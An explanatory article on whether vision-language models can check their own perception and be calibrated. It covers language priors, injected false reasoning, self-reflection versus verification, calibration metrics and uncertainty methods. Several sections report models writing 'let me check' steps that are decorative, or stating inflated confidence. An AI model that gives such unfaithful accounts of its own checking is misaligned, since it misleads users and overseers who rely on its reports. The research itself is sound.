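# Self-checking in vision-language models: can an AI system know when it has seen wrongly?

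## How a vision-language model comes to say what it sees

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, solve geometry problems from a diagram and operate software from screenshots. The models make mistakes about what is in an image, sometimes about very obvious things. Many newer models also write out long reasoning before they answer, with remarks such as "Wait, let me check the figure again," an example from *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026). Whether such remarks could bring a model's confidence into line with its accuracy, a property called calibration, depends on what produces them, and so on how a model produces any statement about an image.

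A visual claim is a statement about what an image shows. For example, a model shown a photograph with a black cap in it might be asked "What colour is the cap?" and reply "The cap is black."

### From pixels to an answer

Qwen3-VL, a family of openly released models from Alibaba, is a convenient example because Alibaba has published its design. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), each model consists of a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a merger, and a large language model.

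The encoder divides the photograph into square patches, 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The merger then compresses each two-by-two block of patches into a single list, called a visual token, which is the same length as the lists the language model uses for words. *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how models handle text presented as images, gives the number of visual tokens as height times width, divided by 16 × 16 × 4. An image of 896 by 896 pixels has 3,136 patches and becomes 784 visual tokens, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A cap 64 pixels across therefore occupies about four of the 784 tokens. Those four tokens hold only numbers, from which the language model can, if all goes well, work out that "black" is the right word.

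The visual tokens go into the same sequence as the tokens of the question, and the language model processes the whole row. Through a mechanism called attention, each position in the row draws information from the positions before it. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the row and repeats. In symbols, each step draws from

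p(yₜ | I, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where I is the image, q the question and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ the answer so far. When the model reaches the last word of "The cap is black", it is working from the photograph, the question and the three words "The cap is".

How much each of these inputs matters changes as the model processes the question and writes its answer. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, measured this by blocking attention to the visual tokens at chosen moments, while keeping everything the model had already computed. When the model gave short, direct answers, blocking the image during the answer did not reduce accuracy, but blocking it while the model processed the question did. The useful visual information had therefore passed into the internal states by the time the first word of the answer appeared. When the model reasoned step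 by step, it still needed the image while writing, until it had put the relevant colours into words. After that, blocking the image made little difference. That last result comes from one model counting objects in synthetic scenes, and Osaka and colleagues leave open whether the written words explain it or whether the answer was already settled internally.

### One sentence, several possible origins

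So "The cap is black" can come from the photograph. It can also come from somewhere else.

A model's answer can also come from a language prior, which is what the model expects from words and general knowledge alone, whatever the image shows. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pair the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach" with a picture of women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball. A model may fill in "volleyball" because that word usually completes such sentences. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a picture of a three-legged peacock. Asked how many legs are visible, models often answer 2. A model can reach a number by counting the legs or by recognising the bird and recalling how many legs birds have. Both methods give 2 for an ordinary peacock,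 so a correct answer about an ordinary picture does not show whether the picture influenced the answer.

Edited pictures show whether a model is answering from the image or from its prior. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original images and 15.1% on edited ones, where 84.5% of its answers matched what the prior would predict. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with familiar logos and animals. Leading models of the time missed a fourth stripe added to the three-stripe Adidas logo and averaged 17.05% accuracy on counting.

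Wang and colleagues have evidence that an inability to count does not fully explain the models' errors. They put sixteen solved examples before the question, mixing unusual and ordinary animals. Across five kinds of task, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 percentage points on pictures that contradict the prior and only 2.9 on pictures that fit it. Since examples in a prompt do not improve a model's vision, the model already had much of the ability it needed, but the prior had been overriding it.

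A model's wrong answer can also come from its own earlier text. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted a false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. Asked the colour of a cap in a photograph, Kimi-VL-A3B answered "black" without the insertion and "red" when the inserted sentence described the cap as red, even though the photograph was still in the input. A language prior is a weak explanation for this error, since caps come in every colour. Across ten models and a set of questions about everyday scenes that each could answer unaided, the models followed the false sentence 46% of the time. When the inserted sentence had no factual content, accuracy stayed at 94%, so the insertion alone did not cause these errors.

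An inserted sentence is not the model's own mistake, but earlier text enters the next prediction in the same way whoever wrote it, and the effect has also been reported with models' own mistakes. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) showed text-only models supporting a wrong answer with further false statements, which the same models rejected when asked about them separately. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) described the equivalent effect in vision-language models.

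Nothing in the wording gives the origin away. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) disabled the small set of attention components that fetch visual information and asked about the colours of objects; the replies stayed fluent and stopped matching the pictures. Nor does a high probability settle it. As *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) points out, a claim can be likely just because it is the sort of thing people write. It proposes comparing the same claim with and without the visual information:

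log p(claim | I) − log p(claim | I₀)

Here I₀ is a version of the image with the relevant content removed. Suppose "the banana is yellow" has probability 0.95 with the photograph and 0.93 without it. The difference of natural logarithms is about 0.02, so the photograph barely changed the probability. If "the cap is black" goes from 0.20 to 0.95, the difference is about 1.56. The second claim is grounded, meaning that it depends on the image. The banana claim may be true, and the model may even have read it from the photograph, but the claim's high probability is not evidence that it did.

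### Perception errors and reasoning errors

Suppose a model is asked how many more black caps than red ones are on a shelf that holds five black and three red. If it counts four black caps and answers "one", it has made a perception error, but if it counts both colours correctly and answers "three", it has made a reasoning error. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning about images, makes a similar distinction. It defines a visual perception error as misidentifying an object, a spatial relation or a symbol, and a reasoning error as an invalid step or a missing premise. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) also classes wrong colours, wrong counts and misread text as perception errors. A manual analysis in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) attributed roughly 90% of failures on vision-centred tasks to one kind or the other.

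A model can register the evidence in a picture and still answer against it, which makes it hard to tell whether it failed to see. Fang and colleagues took cases where a model stuck to a wrong word like "volleyball" despite the picture, and asked it simpler questions. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, confirmed that the right activity was in the picture 92.9% of the time and scored 87.5% on questions about who was doing what. But it scored 16.1% on questions like "Are the women playing volleyball?", where the correct answer was no. Some of the gap may come from a habit of saying yes, since the correct answer to all the easier questions was yes. That habit is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because the same model scored 59.8% on the "no" questions in cases where the picture did overrule its first guess.

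Checking the two errors requires different evidence. Anyone can find the bad subtraction by rereading the text. But "four black caps" reads just as well as "five black caps", so checking the count requires looking at the picture.

### Chain of thought and how models learn to write it

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, helps with some visual tasks and hurts with others. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared step-by-step answers with direct ones in 14 models that had no special training for long reasoning. Writing out the steps raised average performance by 6.1% on mathematics and 4.9% on questions about several images, but lowered it by 4.8% on counting objects and 4.6% on locating them.

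Developers often release two versions of a model, a thinking model trained to write long reasoning before it answers and an instruct model that answers more directly. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL on long worked solutions, then to imitate a stronger model, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and a rule, program or second model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The Qwen team used some of this reinforcement learning to counter language priors, rewarding the model for counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures and for reading difficult clock faces.

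However, when training scores the final answer, the reward for a correct one reinforces the whole chain of thought, including any phrase like "let me check the image", whether or not that phrase contributed to the result.

### Reflection, verification and correction

Three terms keep apart what that phrase runs together.

Self-reflection is text in which a model questions or reconsiders its own output. A reader can identify it from the wording, without knowing the right answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a strict definition, counting a step only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning. Jin and colleagues distinguish visual reflection ("Maybe I misinterpreted the object in the picture") from verbal reflection, which is about the argument.

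Self-verification is a test by a model of its own claim, with a result that depends on whether the claim is true. If a test can end in "keep" or "reject", this requires

P(reject | claim false) > P(reject | claim true)

A routine that approves everything fails the condition, however careful it sounds, and so does one that rejects at random.

Self-correction is a change of answer after self-reflection or self-verification. The word suggests an improvement, but the definition does not require one.

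A model may say that a cap is black, write "wait, let me look again", and then repeat its answer. This is self-reflection but not self-correction. The text can't show whether it is also self-verification, because if the cap really is black, a good check would produce the same answer. In mathematics without images, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found that over 90% of reflections in eight reasoning models left the answer unchanged, and that mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. But the 2% is a share of all reflections, including the many that followed an answer that was already right. To judge whether a model is checking its claim, one needs to know what would have happened if the claim had been false.

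Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, ran a test of that kind, again on text. They altered numbers in the earlier steps, left a correct self-verification step intact, and asked the model for the result. The model sometimes followed the checking step and recovered the right answer, and sometimes ignored it and gave a wrong one. They call a step decorative when corrupting it barely changes the probability of the model's original answer, whether or not the earlier steps are also corrupted. By their cut-off, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on a standard set of mathematics problems were decorative. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification steps. The corresponding experiment for images swaps the picture partway through.

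**The model silently fixes an error.** Recovery without any self-reflection is common. In the traces that Lyu and colleagues labelled, more than half of the recoveries from a false sentence used the true fact without ever mentioning the false one. Counting the word "wait" to measure checking would miss these recoveries, but they don't prove that the model made an unwritten check. It may have compared the sentence with the picture, or it may have ignored the sentence and answered from the picture. For an object with a usual colour, such as a banana, the language prior could also have supplied the right answer. Memory can supply it too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for silent repairs in text problems and found them only where the questions had probably been in the training data. A silent fix is self-correction only if a hidden check caused it;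 otherwise "recovery", the word Lyu and colleagues use, is safer.

**The model changes a right answer to a wrong one.** By the definition this is self-correction, but it is harmful. A good check must preserve right answers as well as catch errors. Lyu and colleagues added the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" after the inserted statement. On everyday scenes, all ten models then recovered from false statements more often, by 2 to 15 percentage points. On charts the results were mixed. ERNIE-4.5-VL recovered 29.5 points more often, but when the inserted statement was true, it got wrong 11.9% of the questions it had answered correctly without the added sentence. A few points of that loss may be noise, since the test kept only questions that the model had previously got right. Noise cannot explain Qwen3.6-35B's loss on charts, where its accuracy with a true statement was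 79.6% after the cue to check, against about 99% after a neutral sentence. Its recovery from false statements also fell, by 14.5 points.

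## What it means for perception to be calibrated

Suppose a model answers "The cap is black" and adds that it is 80% confident. The cap is either black or it isn't, so one photograph cannot show whether 80% was the right number. Calibration is a property of many claims taken together. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated if

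P(claim true | confidence = p) = p

for every p between 0 and 1. Confidence here means any such number attached to a claim, whether the model writes it out or a researcher computes it from the model's internal probabilities.

If fewer claims are true than the confidence implies, the model is overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers had become more accurate but less well calibrated. A small, older network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a much deeper network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Vision-language models have a similar problem when they state their confidence in words or numbers. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports notable miscalibration across four kinds of task.

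### Three scores and two models

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence (everything between 0.7 and 0.8, say), takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Zero is the best score, but even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely get exactly zero on a small test. With 100 answers at 80% confidence, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about three points.

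The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared gap between each confidence cᵢ and the outcome zᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Lower scores are better here too. If a claim has a true chance p of being right, the expected penalty for reporting confidence c is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when c equals p, so a system does best on average by reporting its confidence honestly.

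AUROC, the third score, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Two hypothetical models each judge 100 photos and get 80 right. Model A's confidence is 80% on every photo. Model B's confidence is 90% on 80 of the photos, where it gets 72 right, and 40% on the other 20, where it gets 8 right.

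Both models have an ECE of zero, because Model A's 80% matches its accuracy and each of Model B's two numbers matches the accuracy of its own group. But only Model B's confidence gives any information about individual photos. Model A gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. For Model B, there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 864 pairs and the same confidence in 672. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (864 + 336) / 1,600 = 0.75. Model B also has the better Brier score, 0.12 compared with 0.16 for Model A.

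*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that Model A's method works for any model whose overall accuracy is known. Real models come close to doing the same. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, asked a small Alibaba model, Qwen2-VL-2B, to name the dish in a photograph from four options and state its confidence. The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56. The probability the model assigned to the words of the same answers had a worse ECE, 0.053, but a much better AUROC, 0.95. Choosing between the two by ECE would therefore have favored the stated confidence, even though it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

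The Brier score does notice the difference between A and B, but it mixes in something else. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide for psychologists, give a standard way to split it into three parts:

Brier = a(1 − a) + calibration − resolution

Here a is overall accuracy. Calibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each confidence level, and resolution is the average squared distance between each level's accuracy and a. For both models, the first term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the calibration term is zero. The whole difference between them comes from resolution, which is zero for Model A and 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04 for Model B.

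The first term depends only on how often the model is right. A third model that gets 95 of 100 photos right and always says 95% would have a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than Model B's, though its confidence doesn't indicate which five photos it got wrong. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) criticizes both ECE and the Brier score for conflating how much a model knows with how well its confidence tracks what it knows.

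Fleming and Lau also describe the opposite case. A person taking a quiz gets 60% of the questions right, and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. Her confidence is much too high overall, but it perfectly separates her right answers from her wrong ones.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (always 80%) | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Model B (90% or 40%) | 80% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
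| Third model (always 95%) | 95% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Quiz-taker (90% or 80%) | 60% | 0.38 | 1 | 0.26 |

Someone who knew the quiz-taker's habits could correct her numbers by reading 90% as "right" and 80% as "wrong". This wouldn't work for Model A, which gives the same number for every answer. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of how to train language models to state their confidence, reports all three scores together because a model can be well calibrated on average and still fail to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

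### Answering only when confident

The most direct use of confidence is to decide when a model should answer and when it should abstain, perhaps handing the photo to a person. Researchers call the share of cases the model answers its coverage, and the share of those answers that are wrong its risk. Model A can only answer all the photos or none of them, whatever the confidence threshold. With a threshold anywhere between 40% and 90%, Model B answers 80 photos and gets 72 right, so its coverage is 80% and its risk is 10%.

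Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested abstention with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model's error rate fell from 23.6% when it answered nearly everything to 9.4% when a threshold limited it to answering 63.7% of the questions.

The right threshold depends on how serious mistakes are, and calibration matters here as well as sorting. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and passing a photo to a person carries a penalty of 3. The average penalty for answering is 10 × (1 − p), which is less than 3 when p is above 0.7, so the model should answer whenever p is above 0.7. Under that rule, Model A answers everything and its 20 errors add up to a penalty of 200. Model B makes 8 errors and passes on 20 photos, for a total of 140. The quiz-taker, given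 100 questions, answers all of them because she is 80% confident even in her wrong answers, and her 40 errors add up to 400. If her confidence had been calibrated, she would have passed on exactly those 40 questions, for a total of 120.

However, abstaining cannot bring Model B's error rate below 10% at any threshold, because 10% of the answers in its most confident group are wrong. Strict targets can also make real systems abstain on most claims. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) cites a study in which keeping false claims below 5%, on questions about whether an object was present, meant abstaining on more than 80% of claims.

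When the numbers are not calibrated, developers can set the threshold from labelled examples instead. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) splits a model's response into single visual claims, scores each one, and picks the lowest threshold at which a cautious estimate of the error rate stays within the target. To be 95% sure that the error rate above one pre-chosen threshold is under 5%, a developer needs at least 59 labelled claims above it, all correct. The guarantee covers only new claims that resemble the labelled ones.

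### A calibrated answer is not a calibrated reading

All of these scores depend on what the test marks as right or wrong, and most tests mark the final answer. Take the shelf with five black caps and three red ones. A model that counts four black and two red will say there are two more black caps than red, which is correct, although it misread both colours. The chance of a right answer therefore has two sources:

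P(answer right) = P(read right) · P(answer right | read right) + P(misread) · P(answer right | misread)

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label 7,000 pieces of reasoning from seven vision-language models. GPT-4o judged the visual claims accurate in 43.3% of them. The final answer was right in 87.8% of those cases and in 26.9% of the rest, so overall accuracy was 0.433 × 0.878 + 0.567 × 0.269, or about 53%. A model that reported 53% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated about its answers, but that figure would overstate the chance that it had read the image correctly by about ten points.

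By the same figures, roughly 29% of the right answers came without accurate visual claims. This estimate is uncertain because GPT-4o had the correct answers, which may have influenced its judgement of the readings. Also, 1,421 of the 7,000 texts did not refer to the image, so some of the "inaccurate" ones may have made no visual claim. But Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*, found the same percentage when they checked by hand the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, on 150 IQ-test-style puzzles. The model solved 41% of them, and about 18 of its 62 right answers (29%) contained an error of visual perception. With so few answers, the close agreement is partly luck.

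A model can also read an image correctly and still give a wrong answer. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) traced 67% of the errors it examined to perception and the rest to faulty logic, bad arithmetic or an answer that contradicted the model's own steps. If a developer lowered a model's visual confidence after every wrong answer, about a third of those corrections would reduce confidence in a reading that may have been correct.

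The obvious remedy is to grade the model's reading of the image separately, but the labels for that seldom exist. A typical dataset pairs each image with a question and the correct answer, but doesn't list everything the model should have seen in the image. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026), which trains models to give separate confidence scores for seeing and reasoning, had to use a stand-in for the missing labels.

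Another approach is to test perception directly. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) asks a model simple questions about the figure in a problem, and separately gives it the problem in words. Failing only the first test suggests an error in perception, and failing only the second suggests one in reasoning. Some models pass both and still fail the original problem. So a correct reply to "How many black caps are there?" is good evidence that a model can count the caps, but weaker evidence that it counted them correctly while working on a longer question.

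### How psychologists separate seeing from knowing that one has seen

Psychologists have developed measures of how well people judge their own perception, an ability called perceptual metacognition. In a typical experiment, a participant completes hundreds of trials, each time looking at a faint pattern, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence, perhaps from 1 to 4.

How well the person sees is a question about the answers alone. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"):

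d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. Someone who reports a pattern on 84% of the trials that have one and on 16% of the trials that don't has a d′ of about 2. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero.

A separate question is how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from errors, which Fleming and Lau call metacognitive sensitivity. They distinguish it from metacognitive bias, a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. A shy participant may see well but rate every answer as a guess. The AUROC of the confidence ratings, the same measure used for Models A and B, is one measure of sensitivity that bias should not affect.

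But AUROC also depends on how well the person sees, which is a problem when comparing models. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a participant who performs at chance. The right answers are lucky guesses, so nothing in the person's perception could distinguish them from the wrong ones. To allow for this, researchers calculate the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. They call this meta-d′ and divide it by the person's actual d′ to get a ratio that Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency. If the participant with a d′ of 2 has a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, meaning that 30% of the evidence behind the participant's decisions was lost when judging them.

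*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on existing data from human experiments. When the patterns were easier to see, AUROC rose by more than two standard deviations on average. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ hardly changed, though it overcorrected slightly for difficulty. Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect. For vision-language models, a higher AUROC on sharp photos than on blurred ones, or for a large model than for a small one, may only mean that the task was easier.

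The ratio applies only to questions that offer a choice between two alternatives, such as "Is there a cap in the picture?", and not to open-ended ones such as "What is in the picture?" *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* partly corrects its own earlier version, which had applied the ratio to open-ended text questions. Using the ratio on such questions forces the result close to 1 whatever the model does.

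Fleming and Lau caution that poor sorting can come from faulty perception rather than faulty self-assessment. A person who vividly hallucinates a pattern will report it with high confidence and be wrong, even though the confidence accurately reflects the experience. Better self-assessment would not help this person much without some other evidence about what was on the screen.

### What visual confidence has to do

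Suppose 50 of Model A's 100 photos were taken in daylight and 50 at dusk, and it got 47 of the daylight photos and 33 of the dusk photos right. Its constant 80% confidence is calibrated for the whole set, but 14 points too low by day and 14 points too high at dusk. To be useful, visual confidence has to fall by as much as accuracy does when the image gets worse. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Ferdous found that compression and blur barely affected how well Qwen2-VL-2B recognised food, so they should hardly change its confidence. Severe darkening cut its accuracy from 99% to 22%, yet its average stated confidence fell by only about three points, to 87%. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain, because *Bigger or Cheaper?* reports 60% accuracy for the same model and darkening, but 87% confidence would be too high in either case. The discrepancy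 probably comes from differences in prompting or scoring.

Besides being lower for dark photos, a model's confidence has to help separate right claims from wrong ones within the same kind of image. If Model A gave 94% confidence for every claim by day and 66% for every claim at dusk, it would be calibrated in both conditions, but its confidence still wouldn't show which dusk claims were more likely to be right. Confidence also has to vary within a single image, where the presence of a cap may be obvious and its colour hard to make out.

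Finally, a given confidence has to imply the same error rate on kinds of image that weren't used to set the threshold. Ortiz tested this by cutting each video from about 18 frames to 6. The median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model cannot detect when it lacks evidence. That seems too harsh, because Ortiz's own figures show that the old threshold still kept errors at about 9%. It did so because the model cleared it on only 53.7% of the questions, down from 63.7%.

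In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous used clean food photos to set a threshold on the probability of the answer's words, then applied it unchanged to damaged photos. Under strong glare, a compressed version of the 2-billion-parameter model gave confident wrong answers on 12% of all photos. A compressed 7-billion-parameter model answered only 39 of the 100 darkest photos. All 39 answers were correct, but that result is still compatible with a true error rate of about 7%.

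## Ways to read a model's confidence in what it sees

Ferdous found with food photos that the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer can separate right answers from wrong ones far better than the model's stated confidence. A tester can also ask the model whether its answer is correct, repeat the question ten times and count how often the answers agree, or hide part of the image and see what changes.

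### The probability of the answer's words

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

P(answer) = p(y₁ | I, q) · p(y₂ | I, q, y₁) · …

If the three words of "a black cap" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68. Longer answers get lower products just because they have more factors, so many studies instead use the geometric mean, which is 0.88 here. Others use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next words and is zero when one word gets all of it. For a multiple-choice question, the tester can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D.

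These numbers require no extra computation, because the model produces them anyway. The developer of a closed model decides whether outsiders can see them. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) obtained them for OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose *VLM-UQBench* is a benchmark of uncertainty measures, could not get them for Google's Gemini models.

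One weakness is that the probability measures confidence in the wording rather than in what the model sees. A model that splits its probability between "black" and "dark" looks unsure, even though both words may describe the same reading of the photo. In a long answer, many words also have little to do with the image. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) gives more weight to the words that matter most and depend most on the image, and this sorted answers better than the plain scores did.

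Written reasoning causes a bigger problem because it gives away the answer before the model states it. The probability of the final answer then mostly measures whether that answer follows from the reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) gives the example of a measuring question where the right answer was 2 inches and the model said 3. As the model's reasoning moved towards 3, the probability of that answer rose above its level without reasoning.

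Welch and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen3-VL-8B, using questions that combine a picture with general knowledge. They blanked out every mention of the final answer in the model's reasoning and recomputed the probability the model gave that answer. To measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, they used the prediction rejection ratio, which tracks how fast the error rate falls as the least confident answers are discarded. The ratio is 0 if answers are discarded at random and 1 if every wrong answer is discarded before any right one. Blanking out the answer raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model reached without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

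### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Here the tester shows the model the image, the question and the model's own answer, and asks whether the answer is correct, yes or no. The confidence is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

so if "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, it is 0.75. Researchers often call this P(True). It measures whether the model endorses the answer, so a split between "black" and "dark" no longer matters. It takes one more short run of the model. On a closed model that hides its probabilities, the tester gets only the yes or the no.

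A model's endorsement of its own answer can be misleading when the photo is bad. For part of *VLM-UQBench*, Wang and colleagues used 150 flawed photos (blurred or badly lit, for example) and 150 clean ones, all taken by blind people who had asked questions about them. A good uncertainty measure should be higher for the flawed photos. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.27 at telling the two groups apart, so the model was usually more confident about the flawed photos.

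This may be more reasonable than it looks. In a separate run, the same model declined to answer for 27% of the flawed photos and 2% of the clean ones. "The picture is too blurry to tell" can be a correct answer, and "yes" is then the right judgment of it, but that "yes" does not mean that the model could see the object.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. If seven out of ten answers are "black", the confidence in that answer is 0.7. When answers are free text, the tester first groups those with the same meaning. A popular variant, semantic entropy, measures how widely the answers spread over these groups.

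Sampling several answers works on any closed model, and the number of tokens needed depends on how long the answers are. In Byun, Corbeil and colleagues' *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), open-ended answers about medical images averaged 7 tokens, so ten samples took about 72 tokens, compared with 40 for a single answer with a stated confidence. With written reasoning, ten samples took about 1,445 tokens.

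Agreement between a model's repeated answers measures how stable the answer is, and an answer that comes from a language prior can be very stable even when it is wrong. Asked how many legs a three-legged peacock in a picture has, a model may say "2" ten times out of ten. In *VAUQ*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) used ViLP, a dataset that pairs each question with pictures that fit common expectations and pictures that contradict them. On this dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, barely better than chance.

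A measure of agreement between repeated answers can also score well partly because it tracks answer length. With Gemma 4 12B, a 2026 Google model, semantic entropy separated the flawed photos in *VLM-UQBench* from the clean ones with an AUROC of 0.77. Answer length alone reached 0.87, probably because the model declined to answer for 71% of the flawed photos, and a refusal is longer than a one-word answer such as "black". When Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the AUROC of the best measure based on repeated answers fell to 0.67.

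### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This adds only a few tokens and works on every model, which is why so many studies rely on it. But the percentage is generated text, and it may not track the probabilities inside the model.

In 2025, Xuan and colleagues compared the stated confidence of instruct models, models that reason in text, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, that can also work with the image as they reason. The tasks covered image and video understanding, factual questions and mathematics. Each model had to reason step by step, then give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The table shows results from MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, and MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams.

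| | Kind of model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | reasons with images | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | reasons with images | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | reasons in text | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | instruct | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | instruct | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |

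Accuracy can't explain the whole pattern, because o1 was nearly as accurate as o3 on MMMU-Pro but had five times its calibration error. Xuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning with images improves calibration. That is possible, but the evidence is two models from one company that hasn't published how it trained them. One of the two, o4-mini, was also much closer to o1 than to o3 on the mathematics problems. The study reports only ECE, so o3's low figure doesn't show that the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

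The clearest example of misleading stated confidence comes from problems that exist in two forms, such as a mathematical function given as a formula or as a graph. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.008 with text and 0.353 with images. It got 60.3% of the image versions right, so if nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence on them was about 96%. The model was also highly confident with text, but there its confidence closely matched its accuracy.

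Xuan and colleagues tried to improve calibration by having the model describe the image and rate its confidence in the description before solving the problem. Across all the problems given as images, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 0.431 to 0.365. Accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which alone would cut an overconfident model's ECE by about 0.033, so roughly half the gain may have come from more correct answers rather than better confidence estimates.

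### Hiding the part of the image that matters

None of the four signals so far shows whether an answer is grounded. Masking tests for that directly. VAUQ, the method of Park and colleagues, has four steps:

1. The model answers the question, and a program records the average entropy of the answer's words, H(full).
2. The program adds up how strongly the answer draws on each visual token through attention in the model's middle layers. It selects the tokens with the highest totals, often between 30% and 60% of the image.
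3. It blocks attention to those tokens and recalculates the entropy of the same answer, H(masked).
4. It combines the two numbers:

score = H(full) − α · [H(masked) − H(full)]

A lower score means a more trustworthy answer, and α sets how much the masking counts. With α = 0.6 and made-up numbers, suppose the entropy for the peacock's "2 legs" is 0.2 with the full image and 0.25 with the bird hidden, which gives a score of 0.17. For "The cap is black", entropy rises from 0.3 to 1.1 when the cap is hidden, which gives −0.18. Entropy alone would favour the peacock answer, but VAUQ favours the cap answer.

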